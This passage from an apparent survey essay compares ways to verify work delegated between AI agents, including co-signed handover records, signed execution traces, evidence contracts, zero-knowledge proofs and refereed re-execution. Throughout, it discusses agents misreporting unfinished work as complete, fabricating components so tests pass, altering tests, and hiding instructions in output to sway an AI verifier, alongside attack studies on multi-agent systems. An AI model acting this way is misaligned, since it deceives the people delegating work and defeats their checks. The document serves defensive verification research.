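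Liu and Yu acknowledge that this design doesn't prevent a hijacked model from writing a false report. The runtime would sign that report like any other, and the record would correctly identify the company that released it.

### Why both sides must sign a handover

A record of the output doesn't show who asked for the work. Suppose each new record contains a hash of the delegator's record, and only the delegatee signs it. This scheme fails if someone steals the delegatee's key, even though nobody can change an earlier record without breaking the hash in the next one.

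Suppose a thief has the signing key of C's company and a copy of any genuine record from B's company. The thief computes the hash of B's record, puts it in a false record of B delegating a job to C, and signs that with C's key. A verifier finds a valid signature from C and a correct hash of a real record from B, and accepts the link. B never delegated the job, but the format has no place for B to agree or refuse. Liu and Yu also tried a version in which one hash, a Merkle root, summarises the whole path so far. This version fails in the same way because the thief can recompute that hash too.

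Their solution is for both deployers to sign the same description of the handover. Let H be the hash function, R_B the record from B's company and R_C the new record from C's company, without the two handover signatures. The software encodes these as a single message, with a label that prevents anyone from reusing the signatures for another purpose:

t = encode(label, H(R_B), R_C)

B's company and C's company each sign t. The thief, who has C's key, can produce C's signature but not B's, so the verifier rejects the invented handover. To get past this check, the thief would have to forge B's signature or find two messages with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do either. If only C, the delegatee, had to sign, the thief would succeed every time.

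Two companies acting together, or a thief with both their keys, can still invent a handover between them. A company can also rewrite its own internal handovers, because these need only its own signature. The delegator's signing service has to be online, and the delegation fails if the service refuses to sign or takes too long.

An auditor could also misread the delegator's signature. C's record includes the hash of C's output, and in Liu and Yu's live test the delegator signed after the delegatee had produced its text. B's signature would therefore cover a hash of C's false report. The signature would mean that B had authorised the handover, but an auditor could easily take it to mean that B had accepted the work.

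### Tests of the co-signed records

Liu and Yu's software rejected all 27,000 altered records in their main tests. The alterations included removing an agent from the middle of a chain, moving a record to a different chain, and revising a record that later ones depended on. The tests covered the two single-signature formats and the co-signed one, all with uncompromised keys. Liu and Yu treat the result as a check that the software follows its rules, not as a measure of how well it would resist new attacks.

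A smaller test came closer to real delegation. One agent found another through its A2A card and sent it a task. The second agent called an MCP tool, and a local language model wrote the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks in each of three versions:

| Version | Records that passed verification | Average time per task | Evidence per task | Handover invented with a stolen delegatee key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
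| No signed evidence | none to check | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes | no evidence to check |
| Delegatee signs | 30 of 30 | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | accepted |
| Both deployers sign | 30 of 30 | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | rejected |

The version with two signatures does more work than the version with one but was faster, so much of the difference in total time is probably noise from the language model. The direct measurements of each step are a better guide. Issuing a co-signed record took 11.6 milliseconds and verifying it took 16.7, compared with 681 for the model to write its answer.

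Liu and Yu also put the two signers and a coordinator on three Amazon cloud servers in separate data-centre zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed. Issuing a record took 3.7 milliseconds on average, and verifying one took 5.0. The system rejected a reused record, an unregistered delegator and a cancelled key. The cloud figures exclude encrypted connections and the time a model takes. The researchers ran every service themselves, so the tests do not show how well independent companies would manage the keys or the list of trusted deployers.

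### A signed history of the whole task

A hash can prove that a file is the original, but an investigator still has to find the file. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) uses records that contain the text of the work itself. The paper studies systems in which no agent plans the whole task. Each agent does the part it can, then passes the results so far and the remaining work to another agent.

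The user starts by signing a message that contains the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to take part. The agent at step i then adds a message with these fields:

mᵢ = (task ID, time, i, deadline, sender, receiver, work done, work remaining, allowed agents, H(mᵢ₋₁))

The agent signs H(mᵢ) and sends the whole history to the next agent. The last field of each message contains the hash of the previous message. If someone changes mᵢ₋₁, its hash will no longer match the one that an agent signed as part of mᵢ. Laws and colleagues call the resulting record a verified execution trace.

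This record reduces privacy because every agent sees the results of those before it, and the user eventually sees all of them, so B could not hide from A that it had used C. The protocol also doesn't prevent an agent from signing two different versions of the same step and sending them to different agents, but an auditor who obtains both versions has proof that the agent cheated.

### Thirteen attacks and their damage

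To test the trace, Laws and colleagues first attacked a system without it. They used teams of four agents, one of them malicious, on HiddenBench, a set of problems in which each agent has only part of the information needed for the answer. They ran 20 problems five times each, with GPT-6.1 Sol and with Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model. They devised 13 attacks with three general aims. The first two columns below show the worst results for either model in runs where the task reached the malicious agent. The last column comes from a later test of the auditor on GPT-6.1 Sol's runs.

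| Aim of the attack | Worst damage | Attacker among the auditor's suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Make the team return a wrong answer | every task that the team could otherwise solve failed | 83% to 100% |
| Waste time or money | 7.7 times as much text for the models to read, or 3.2 times the running time | 92% to 100% |
| Obtain other agents' private information | 94% of the relevant past tasks in an agent's memory leaked | 100% |

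The damage varied widely within each group. With GPT-6.1 Sol, attacks that corrupted only intermediate results caused fewer than half of the tasks to fail, because other agents sometimes reached the right answer anyway. An attempt to extract the same model's private instructions recovered almost nothing.

### How the auditor assigns blame

After a task, an auditor first runs six cryptographic checks:

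1. Every message has a valid signature from its sender.
2. Every hash matches the previous message.
3. The task, deadline and list of allowed agents never change, and every participant is on the list.
4. The agent named as receiver at each step is the sender at the next, and no step number is missing.
5. The times are in order and within the deadline.
6. The final message is addressed to the user and contains a result.

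These checks can catch an agent that rewrites the user's conditions, but not one that follows the protocol while lying about its work. So the auditor also gives an AI model a summary of each step: the work the agent received, the part it kept, its result and the part it passed on. The model has to name the malicious agent and explain its choice.

On average, the auditor's suspects included the attacker in 98% of attacks. Agents that checked the full history could catch four of the 13 kinds of attack while the task was still running, but in these cases the auditor was left with two suspects. If a receiver reports a bad signature, the sender may have sent a bad message or the receiver may be lying, and the auditor cannot tell which. A result with two suspects has a precision of only 50%, which lowers the average precision to 83%.

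The most relevant attack for the invoice job is when an agent passes a false intermediate result to the next agent. It was also the hardest to trace, with 83% of cases attributed correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the auditor's prompt. An older prompt, written to find unintentional failures, identified the attacker in 49% of these cases. Across seven kinds of attack, it identified the attacker in 64% of cases, while the new prompt averaged 96%.

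The 98% figure depends on favourable conditions. Laws and colleagues told the model in its prompt that exactly one agent was malicious and that it must name one even if none looked guilty. The model would therefore accuse an innocent agent on an honest run, and they do not report a false accusation rate. They also assumed that attackers do not collude and that users are honest. The traces came from the earlier attack experiments, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to this auditor.

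Laws and colleagues say that a user can call the auditor when something seems wrong, such as a bad answer or an unusually high bill. That is a reasonable way to investigate a known failure, but if A receives "completed, no mismatches" on time and at the agreed price, it has no reason to call the auditor.

### The three designs compared

| | Who signs | What the signatures tie together | What the design assumes |
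|---|---|---|---|
| *AIP* | The delegator signs each delegation, and the agent that did the work signs the completion | Permissions, budget and purpose at each hop, with a hash of the result | Keys stay secret, verifiers apply every rule, and self-reported results are honest |
| Liu and Yu | The deployer's runtime signs each output, and both deployers sign each handover between companies | The exact output, the deployer that released it and the delegator that authorised the handover | The runtime is faithful, the list of deployers is sound, and a thief has at most one of the two keys |
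| Laws and colleagues | The user signs the task, and each agent signs its own step | The text of each result and of the remaining work, with everything that came before | Users are honest, attackers do not collude, and the auditor is trustworthy |

The designs could work together. AIP controls what C may do, Liu and Yu's records protect B against an invented handover, and the trace preserves the wording of each request, so a reader can see where "check every invoice" became "check a sample".

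### Every signature verifies and 50 invoices remain unchecked

Suppose the invoice chain uses all three. C stays within its permissions but checks only 30 of the 80 invoices, then reports "completed, no mismatches". C signs an AIP completion block containing the hash of this report. The runtime at C's company signs the same hash, and B's company co-signs the handover. The trace shows that B asked for 80 checks and that C returned its report before the deadline. A verifier finds every signature valid, every hash correct and every agent authorised, even though C did not check 50 of the invoices.

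The trace would help if C had reported carelessly, for example by returning a table with 30 rows after a request for 80, because anyone who counted the rows would see the shortfall. But if C returned 80 rows marked "match", the answer would agree with the request, and neither the six checks nor an AI model reading the trace would have any evidence of the missing work.

AIP's counter-signed level would change the result only if B did its own checking. If B signed without checking, A would have a second signature on the same false statement. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that a signature certifies only where a message came from.

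The signed records would still be useful. If a supplier's complaint exposed the missing checks three months later, C's company could not deny making its report, and B's company could not claim it had asked for only 30. The prospect of such a dispute also gives C's company a reason to test its agent's reports before its software signs them. This incentive depends on somebody eventually finding the mistake, so signed records are most useful alongside at least occasional checks of the work itself.

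### Records that the agent's side does not write

Liu and Yu's assumption of a faithful runtime is demanding. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it fails by making the software around a coding agent write false records. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. It protected each record with a hash chain, and the chain verified in all 28 runs because it shows only that nobody changed the record after the software wrote it.

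Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected tool calls that the model had requested and recorded neither the requests nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The proposed remedy is a second record, kept outside the agent's software, of the messages between that software and the model. An automated comparison of the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a test on a different set, human readers had only the agent's own record, and a majority of three readers noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean records.

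Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a better signature cannot replace a second record. In a constructed case, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The gateway can reveal the extra email because the agent does not control the gateway. Its record still does not establish who sent that email, since a person might have used the same account.

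Zhao recommends that anyone making a claim about an agent first state which records would settle it and who writes them. For the invoice job, the claim could be that C looked up each of the 80 delivery records on 1 December, and the database operator's log could settle it. If that log is complete and shows 30 look-ups, it contradicts the claim. If part of the log is missing, the auditor should call the claim "undecidable" and name the missing part.

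*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a way for outside services to supply such records routinely. When an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log designed to expose any later change. The owner can collect the receipts without relying on the agent or the company that runs it. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

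With this system, the delivery database would issue 30 receipts for C's look-ups, and A's company could compare that number with the 80 it expected. The comparison would work only if the company could find every receipt. Figuera warns that a public log can return some genuine receipts and withhold others, so 30 receipts do not prove that C made only 30 look-ups. Work that calls no outside service leaves no receipts, and a dishonest service can sign a false one.

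Adoption is the more immediate obstacle. According to Figuera, no service issued these receipts in 2026, and none yet had a reason to. On 6 July, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) declined a request for a session on agent auditing, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz have since updated their proposed architecture, but it has no formal standing as a standard and offers no remedy when a service refuses to keep records.

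Regulation may increase demand for signed records. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic event logging, from 2 December 2027 for some uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them.

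## The case for agreeing on evidence before work starts

Signed records of what C reported can't reveal the 50 skipped invoices if nobody asked C for evidence that would expose them. Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator and the delegatee to agree, before work starts, on what evidence will show that the task is done. B would tell C that it needs a result for each invoice in a form B can check, and that "completed, no mismatches" is not enough. If C could not supply this, B would find out before handing over the job.

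### Contract-first decomposition

Under the rule that Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a delegator may hand over a task only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegator splits the task and applies the same rule to each part. It stops when every part has a check that the available delegatees can support, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

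Suppose A's company tells it to "make sure we pay only for what we received". Nobody could easily check whether A had completed that request as a whole, but A could split it into finding the delivery record for each invoice, comparing the quantities, and deciding what to do about any mismatch. The first two steps have definite answers. Deciding whether one missing box is worth a complaint takes judgement, so A could leave that to an employee. The framework allows a delegator to assign parts of a task to people.

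The delegator then writes a specification that covers each party's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report progress and which certifications it needs. A contract pairs the performance requirements with ways to verify them and penalties for breach. It should also protect the delegatee by providing compensation if the delegator cancels and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. If the delivery database went offline for a day, for example, C could ask for a later deadline.

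### The verification_policy field

To build this rule into A2A, Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a "verification_policy" field to the task object. Their example asks for two pieces of evidence, a test log and a zero-knowledge proof:

| Entry | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| mode: "strict" | Not defined, but presumably every listed item is compulsory |
| type: "unit_test_log" | A log of automated tests on the delegatee's code |
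| validator | A named test-running agent, reached through MCP, that validates the log |
| signature_required: true | A signature on the log |
| type: "zk_snark_trace" | A zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly |
| circuit_hash | The hash of the exact computation that the proof must cover |
| proof_protocol: "groth16" | The proof system that the delegatee must use |
| escrow_trigger: true | Presumably, release of the payment from escrow once the evidence passes |

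The delegatee must simulate the verification step before accepting the task. If it can't generate the proof, it must decline while the delegator is still choosing among agents. In a related proposal, the delegator broadcasts a request for quotes, and interested agents reply with signed bids that state a price, an expected duration, a privacy guarantee and a bond. Receiving no bids would mean that the delegator had asked for too much evidence or offered too little money.

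Two companies could already approximate this in A2A 1.0. B could put the policy in the metadata of its first message, and C could answer with the state "rejected" if it couldn't comply. But C's software might ignore the policy there. An extension can't add the policy to the task object, so putting it there would require changing the core protocol. Tomašev and colleagues offer the field only as an illustration, and *AIP* points out that their paper includes no protocol or implementation.

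### A policy for C's 80 invoices

B could send C the following policy, which uses the proposed field names where possible and invents the rest:

```json
{
  "verification_policy": {
    "mode": "strict",
    "artifacts": [
      {
        "type": "per_invoice_table",
        "invoices": "121-200",
        "columns": [
          "invoice_id", "delivery_record_id", "received_by",
          "quantity_billed", "quantity_delivered", "result"
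        ],
        "allowed_results": [
          "match", "mismatch", "record_not_found", "not_checked"
        ],
        "validator": "mcp://invoice-checker.company-b.example",
        "signature_required": true
      }
    ],
    "escrow_trigger": true
  }
}
```

The "received_by" column holds the name of the person who signed for the delivery. If this name appears only in the delivery record, C has to open the record or make up a name. B's checker makes sure that each of the 80 invoices appears once and compares the quantities itself, so it doesn't rely on C's "match". It then opens eight delivery records, chosen at random after C has replied. If C had invented 50 of the 80 rows, the chance that all eight came from the 30 genuine ones would be about 0.02%.

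This policy saves work because finding the right delivery record can be slow, while checking a record whose number is known takes one look-up. It is weaker against small omissions, because if C invented only one row, B would have a 10% chance of opening that record. The "not_checked" option lets C admit to unfinished work, though C would have more reason to use it if B paid for each completed row instead of paying all or nothing.

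B might also want a signed log from the database's operator. If the operator doesn't issue such logs, C can't promise one and would have to decline the job. B would then have to drop the requirement or get the log itself.

### Four kinds of verification

Direct inspection suits results that the delegator has the tools, knowledge and permission to judge, such as code that comes with test cases. B's invoice checker is one example.

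A third party can audit the work when the delegator lacks the expertise or access to check it. The auditor may be a specialised agent, a certified human expert or a panel. For instance, if B were not allowed to see the delivery records, an auditor with access could open the eight records and tell B only whether C's rows were correct.

Cryptographic proof suits a defined computation on known inputs, especially when the parties don't trust each other or the data is private. C could prove that it ran an agreed comparison program without showing B the records.

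The remaining method is to have several agents check the result and reward those that give the majority answer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest it for complex results that an AI model has to judge, where a single model's verdict may be unreliable. Using several agents multiplies the cost, and a majority is good evidence only if the agents make different mistakes. Three agents built on the same model could all misread an invoice in the same way.

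### An experiment with conditions fixed in advance

The best evidence that advance agreement works comes from the data-service experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues, in which agents had often reported failed file copies as done. In further runs, an operator wrote a completion contract before the agent started. For copying, the contract required the file at the target site to match the original's size in bytes within 30 seconds. As before, a hidden program checked this, every three seconds.

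The system accepted a report of completion only if this program had detected that the condition was met. Otherwise, the system told the agent to retry with the correct target, or waited and checked again, for up to three rounds. A copy that succeeded in a later round counted as complete, but the record still showed the missed deadline.

Half of the 112 copying runs had an added delay that made the first deadline impossible to meet. The system accepted 109 runs as complete and marked the other three unverified. Later observations contradicted none of these 109, and none of the 50 deletions the system accepted. For the two models with separate bills, the contracts raised model spending by 5% to 17%.

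Orzechowski and colleagues also tested less thorough checks on the earlier runs without contracts, and compared them with repeated observation up to the deadline:

| Basis for accepting the task | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No error or service-health alarm | 14 | 1 | 11 |
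| An AI model's reading of the agent's transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the data when the agent reported | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The AI judge accepted no failed work, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, so it was useless for that task. Checking the data once worked almost perfectly for copying but poorly for deletion. An agreement about evidence therefore has to specify both what the verifier will look for and when it will look.

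The 109 runs produced no contradictions, but the later observations tested the same condition as the contract, so a file of the right size with corrupted contents would have passed both checks. The experiment also covered only one data service and two simple tasks, and none of the agents was trying to cheat.

Knowing the condition also helped the agents do the work. When the prompt stated it explicitly, runs with a transfer to the wrong target fell from 10 to 0, and omitted transfers fell from 11 to 5.

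A company that delegates the same kind of job every month would want to reuse its check. *AgentProofBench* (2026) tests programs written for this purpose. Each program compares a system's state before and after the work and returns "Pass", "Fail" or "Unknown". The program's code is fixed in advance, so it has to work out from the starting state what the task requires, such as 80 rows one month and 95 the next.

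### Later specifications and their status

Several later proposals turn advance agreement into a specification, but all are still drafts or research designs. The most complete one for paid work is *VCAP* (Stone, 2026). Two agents negotiate the scope, price and verification criteria, and a marketplace holds the payment in escrow. After delivery, a verifier returns a signed pass or fail, and the marketplace releases or refunds the money. If the verifier doesn't answer within the time limit, which is 30 minutes by default, the money stays in escrow until a person decides. A companion draft, *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), links this process to AP2's mandates.

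VCAP has a serious weakness because the criteria fields in the opening request are optional, and the delegatee can put its own instructions to the verifier in its delivery message, including a phrase to look for. C could name the phrase "no mismatches", which its false report contains. C could also set "auto_approve", which skips automated verification and relies on C's word. A marketplace would have to ignore both to keep the benefit of advance agreement. VCAP is an individual Internet-Draft dated 4 September 2026, with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expires on 8 March 2027.

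*ERC-8412*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would prevent anyone from changing the criteria after seeing the work. The payer registers a hash of the criteria and a list of evidence items, each either required or waivable. The blockchain fixes the order of events, so nobody can backdate the criteria. The verifier later marks each item as met, waived, unmet or not applicable. If a required item is unmet, the software rejects a verdict of "satisfied". A dishonest verifier could still mark an item as met, but that would be a specific false statement that others could challenge.

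The draft *ERC-8412* compares agreeing on evidence in advance with registering clinical trials. Researchers could once choose which outcome to report after seeing the data. Leading medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005. A decade later, a project at Oxford compared trials in five major journals with their registry entries and found that switching outcomes was still widespread. Registration had fixed the planned outcomes, but volunteers had to compare them with the published reports by hand. *ERC-8412* automates part of that kind of comparison. It is still under revision, and one reviewer found a combination of ordinary results for which its rules allow no verdict.

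*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the goal as a formula. In its travel example, x stands for the task's records:

Goal(x) ⇔ (x has a hotel booking for each of nights 1, 2 and 3) ∧ (x.visa = granted)

Other clauses limit the spending, the hotels and who may receive the traveller's data. When the agent proves that the goal holds, the system releases the escrow without anyone's approval. If the deadline comes first, it refunds the money. The goal is a statement about records, so a false booking record could still satisfy it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, draws on the DeepMind framework more directly. It combines commitments signed by both parties with a queue for human review.

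Much of the other standards work concerns authority. A2A does not appear to have an extension for completion evidence, but it does have an experimental one for authorization, a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), created in May. According to DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol*, agents need a way to prove qualifications or regulatory status issued by independent bodies, and the extension brings these credentials into A2A tasks. Under an Internet-Draft at the IETF on delegation receipts, the user signs an agent's scope and time window before the agent acts, but the draft does not define what the agent must return. Schrock's *The EMILIA Protocol* (2026), an informational Internet-Draft that expires on 22 January 2027, proposes a broader design for evidence that crosses company boundaries.

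The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three areas as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the early steps as a request for information on securing agents, a concept paper on identity, and listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption. Evidence of completed work could fit within this initiative, but NIST has not made it a separate area of work.

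### Tasks with no checkable outcome

Splitting a task doesn't always make it checkable. Suppose A asks for a report on whether its company should enter a new market. A verifier can check that the sources exist and that the figures match them, but the report could pass both checks and still give bad advice. A strict delegator might even drop the recommendation, the part it most needed, because it has no way to test it.

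Tomašev and colleagues accept that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise marking scheme, and that some errors appear long after a task closes. They would let the delegator challenge a result within an agreed period and send unresolved disputes to a panel of human experts or AI agents. If an error appeared later, the delegatee's reputation would suffer. This is a reasonable way to settle disputes, but it weakens the original rule, because agreeing on who will judge the work is much less precise than agreeing on a test.

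A contract can also accept more than one outcome. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes contracts that define a class of acceptable results, which may include a qualified refusal to answer or a referral to a person. An agent writing a market report could then meet its contract by stating that the evidence was too limited to support a recommendation. This lets the agent be honest instead of bluffing, but the delegator needs to limit refusals and referrals, or an agent could refer every hard case to a person and still claim success.

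### Passing the test and missing the purpose

An agent can also meet the agreed condition in a way that defeats its purpose. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software projects. When a component was missing, an agent could create a replacement, and the tests passed only because of the replacement. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not stop it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that tests of finished code can't show how an agent produced it. The agent may have changed the tests or copied an existing solution.

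Advance agreement could make this worse by telling the agent exactly what it has to pass. Some benchmarks therefore use hidden tests. These can still be combined with advance agreement if the parties agree on the kind of evidence and the checker keeps the sample hidden. For example, C knows that B will open some of the delivery records, but not which eight.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that AI systems exploit loopholes in their stated goals, and they recommend monitoring the work as well as the result when tasks are long or critical. They suggest an optional MCP stream with four levels of detail, from a basic sign that the agent is running to its full internal state. More detail would make shortcuts easier to see, but it would also expose more of the supplier's methods and data. They also warn that a malicious delegatee could hide instructions in its output to manipulate an AI verifier.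 A conventional program that counts rows and compares numbers is much harder to fool this way, so it is the better choice for the checks it can perform.

### The cost of checking

Verification takes time and money, and competition may discourage it. A supplier that checks only 30 of 80 invoices can undercut one that checks them all if buyers can't tell the difference. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to skip expensive safety checks to beat rivals on price or speed unless regulation prevents it.

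Tomašev and colleagues suggest that short, predictable tasks with little at stake could skip the whole procedure, because negotiating a contract and verifying the result might cost more than the task is worth. For other tasks, markets could offer a cheap service for routine work and a more expensive one with stronger checks. But users with less money might then have to accept unverified work, so Tomašev and colleagues also call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

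Their main answer to competition is "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data. No supplier could gain an advantage by skipping a check that all its competitors had to perform. Based on the 5% to 17% in the file experiment, the extra cost could be modest where software can read the result directly, but expert review of subjective work would probably cost far more.

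Tomašev and colleagues assign enforcement to unspecified "governance layers" and don't say how strict the checks should be. If a rule required only some verification, searching C's report for the words "no mismatches" could satisfy it. A useful rule would have to name the failures the check must be able to detect, such as an invoice that nobody compared with its delivery record.

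## The case for proving that a computation was carried out

An agreement about evidence works best when B can check some of C's work or damage C's reputation after a bad report. B may be unable to do either if it found C an hour ago and cannot open the delivery records. Supporters of a stricter approach want strangers' agents to prove that they carried out the computation they were hired for. C could supply a mathematical proof or a statement signed by the processor that did the work. It could also put up a deposit that it loses if somebody re-runs the work and gets a different answer.

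### Hiring an agent that nobody knows

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a protocol for finding and assessing agents through a blockchain, even when the two sides have no earlier relationship. It defines registries for agents' identities, for feedback from clients and for independent checks of agents' work. The checks can use any of the three methods, and the protocol calls for more security for a medical diagnosis than for a pizza order. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion describes the basic problem as Alice not trusting Bob to do a job correctly and Bob not trusting Alice to pay afterwards. Alice could put the payment in escrow, to be released when Bob supplies the agreed proof.

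Relying on feedback from earlier clients would be cheaper than requiring proof, but so far it has been a poor substitute. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004 on three blockchains and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated fake accounts. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

More than 170,000 agents had registered by 13 May 2026, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry for the stronger, independent checks. Under Ethereum's text, the agent's owner requests the check and names the validator, so B, the buyer, would have to decide whether to trust a validator that C's company had picked.

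### A mathematical proof of execution

A succinct proof shows that a stated program, run on stated inputs, gave a stated output. It is short and quick to check compared with the computation. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual steps, which C could apply to the invoices.

C's software first rewrites the program as equations. Let bᵢ be the quantity billed on invoice i and dᵢ the quantity delivered, and let mᵢ be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Each invoice needs two equations:

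mᵢ × (bᵢ − dᵢ) = 0

tᵢ × (bᵢ − dᵢ) = 1 − mᵢ

Here tᵢ is a helper value that C may choose freely. If the quantities are equal, the second equation forces mᵢ to be 1. If they differ, the first forces it to be 0. A final equation sets the reported number of mismatches equal to the sum of (1 − mᵢ) over all 80 invoices. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

C then runs the program, records every value in the equations and commits to them by publishing a short fingerprint, after which it can't change them without detection. B now needs to know that the equations hold, without reading all the values. The software uses random numbers to combine the equations into one large sum, and the sumcheck protocol reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, each with a new random challenge. If one equation is false, C will almost certainly fail the check, whereas B's spot check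 of eight rows would probably miss a single invented row. In practice, the software derives the challenges from hashes of the earlier messages, so C can produce the proof alone and send it as a single file.

C's company would not have to write the equations by hand, because a zero-knowledge virtual machine runs an ordinary program and produces a proof of the run. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to run an existing program that checks mathematical proofs. They found the approach viable, though current tools limit it.

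### A statement signed by the processor

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter the program inside it. The processor hashes the program and uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a statement containing that hash. The program can add hashes of its inputs and output. B checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the one it expected.

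The method is fast because the processor runs the program directly instead of turning it into equations. It can also protect the delegator's data. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegator confirm that the correct, unmodified agent code is running in the protected environment before sending sensitive data.

However, the buyer has to trust the hardware. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the chip vendor's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. An attacker who extracted a signing key could produce valid statements about programs that never ran. This risk matters more in delegation than in ordinary cloud computing, because the party being checked may own the machine.

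*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) compares whom a buyer must trust under three methods of verification. A mathematical proof requires no trust in any particular party, disputed re-execution requires at least one honest challenger, and secure hardware requires an honest and competent manufacturer. The paper considers hardware the weakest of the three and warns that industry is settling on it because it is ready to use, even though researchers have already broken Intel's SGX environment through side channels.

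### Re-running the work after a dispute

The third method grew out of refereed delegation of computation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea. A client gives the same program to two parties. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power finds the first step where they disagree and re-runs only that step.

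Let S₀ be the state of the program at the start, including its inputs, and let Sᵢ be its state after step i. Each step follows a fixed rule:

Sᵢ₊₁ = STEP(Sᵢ)

If two parties agree on S₀ but not on the final state, they must first disagree at some point between the two. To find that point, the referee asks both for a hash of the state halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. *opML* (2024) uses this method for machine learning and halves the disputed stretch in each round.

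Suppose C reports no mismatches, but a challenger runs the same matching program and finds one on invoice 163, the 43rd of C's 80:

| State the referee asks about | Do the two sides agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| After 40 invoices | yes | 41 to 80 |
| After 60 | no | 41 to 60 |
| After 50 | no | 41 to 50 |
| After 45 | no | 41 to 45 |
| After 42 | yes | 43 to 45 |
| After 43 | no | 43 |

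After six questions, the referee only has to compare invoice 163 with its delivery record. The number of rounds grows much more slowly than the length of the program. Halving the disputed stretch each time would take 32 rounds for four billion steps. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion describes a service called AgentChain that divides the stretch into eight parts each time and needs 11 rounds.

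TrueBit, which Teutsch and Reitwießner described in 2019, adapted refereed delegation to blockchains. Such systems are called optimistic because a result stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. In the version Tomašev and colleagues propose, the delegatee puts up a bond before starting, and a challenger must match it. On AgentChain, the winner of a dispute collects both bonds and the escrowed payment.

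The bond has to be large if checks are rare. Suppose C saves $25 by skipping 50 invoices, and somebody re-runs one job in 20. If caught, C loses its $40 fee and its bond. With a 5% chance of being caught, skipping is unprofitable on average only if C would lose more than $500 in total, so the bond must exceed $460. An honest small supplier might not be able to tie up that much money on every job.

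A challenger also earns nothing by re-running an honest job, so if almost everyone is honest, few people have a reason to check. Arun and colleagues say that a working system would need to pay the parties for the original computation and for taking part in disputes. Their guarantee depends on at least one party being honest. If every party lies, the referee can expose all but one of them, but it will accept the last one's wrong answer.

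Re-execution can also require more disclosure than a supplier will accept. Song notes that repeating a closed model's run requires the model's weights, the full text it received and the random seed. Repeating an agent's run would also require a saved copy of every tool's reply, because the delivery database might return something different the next day.

### The cost of checking a large model

Proving a model's output is much harder than proving 80 comparisons. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the prover has to commit to about 600 billion values for a 32-billion-parameter model reading 16,384 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

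The computation needed for a proof has nevertheless fallen quickly. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic and university collaborators released FlashProve, which takes 72 to 94 times the computing time of ordinary use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg's Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own version of the model.

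| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cited in *DiFR*, 2025 | 7 billion | 2,646 s | not reported |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 0.39 s | one A100 |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 51 s | not reported |
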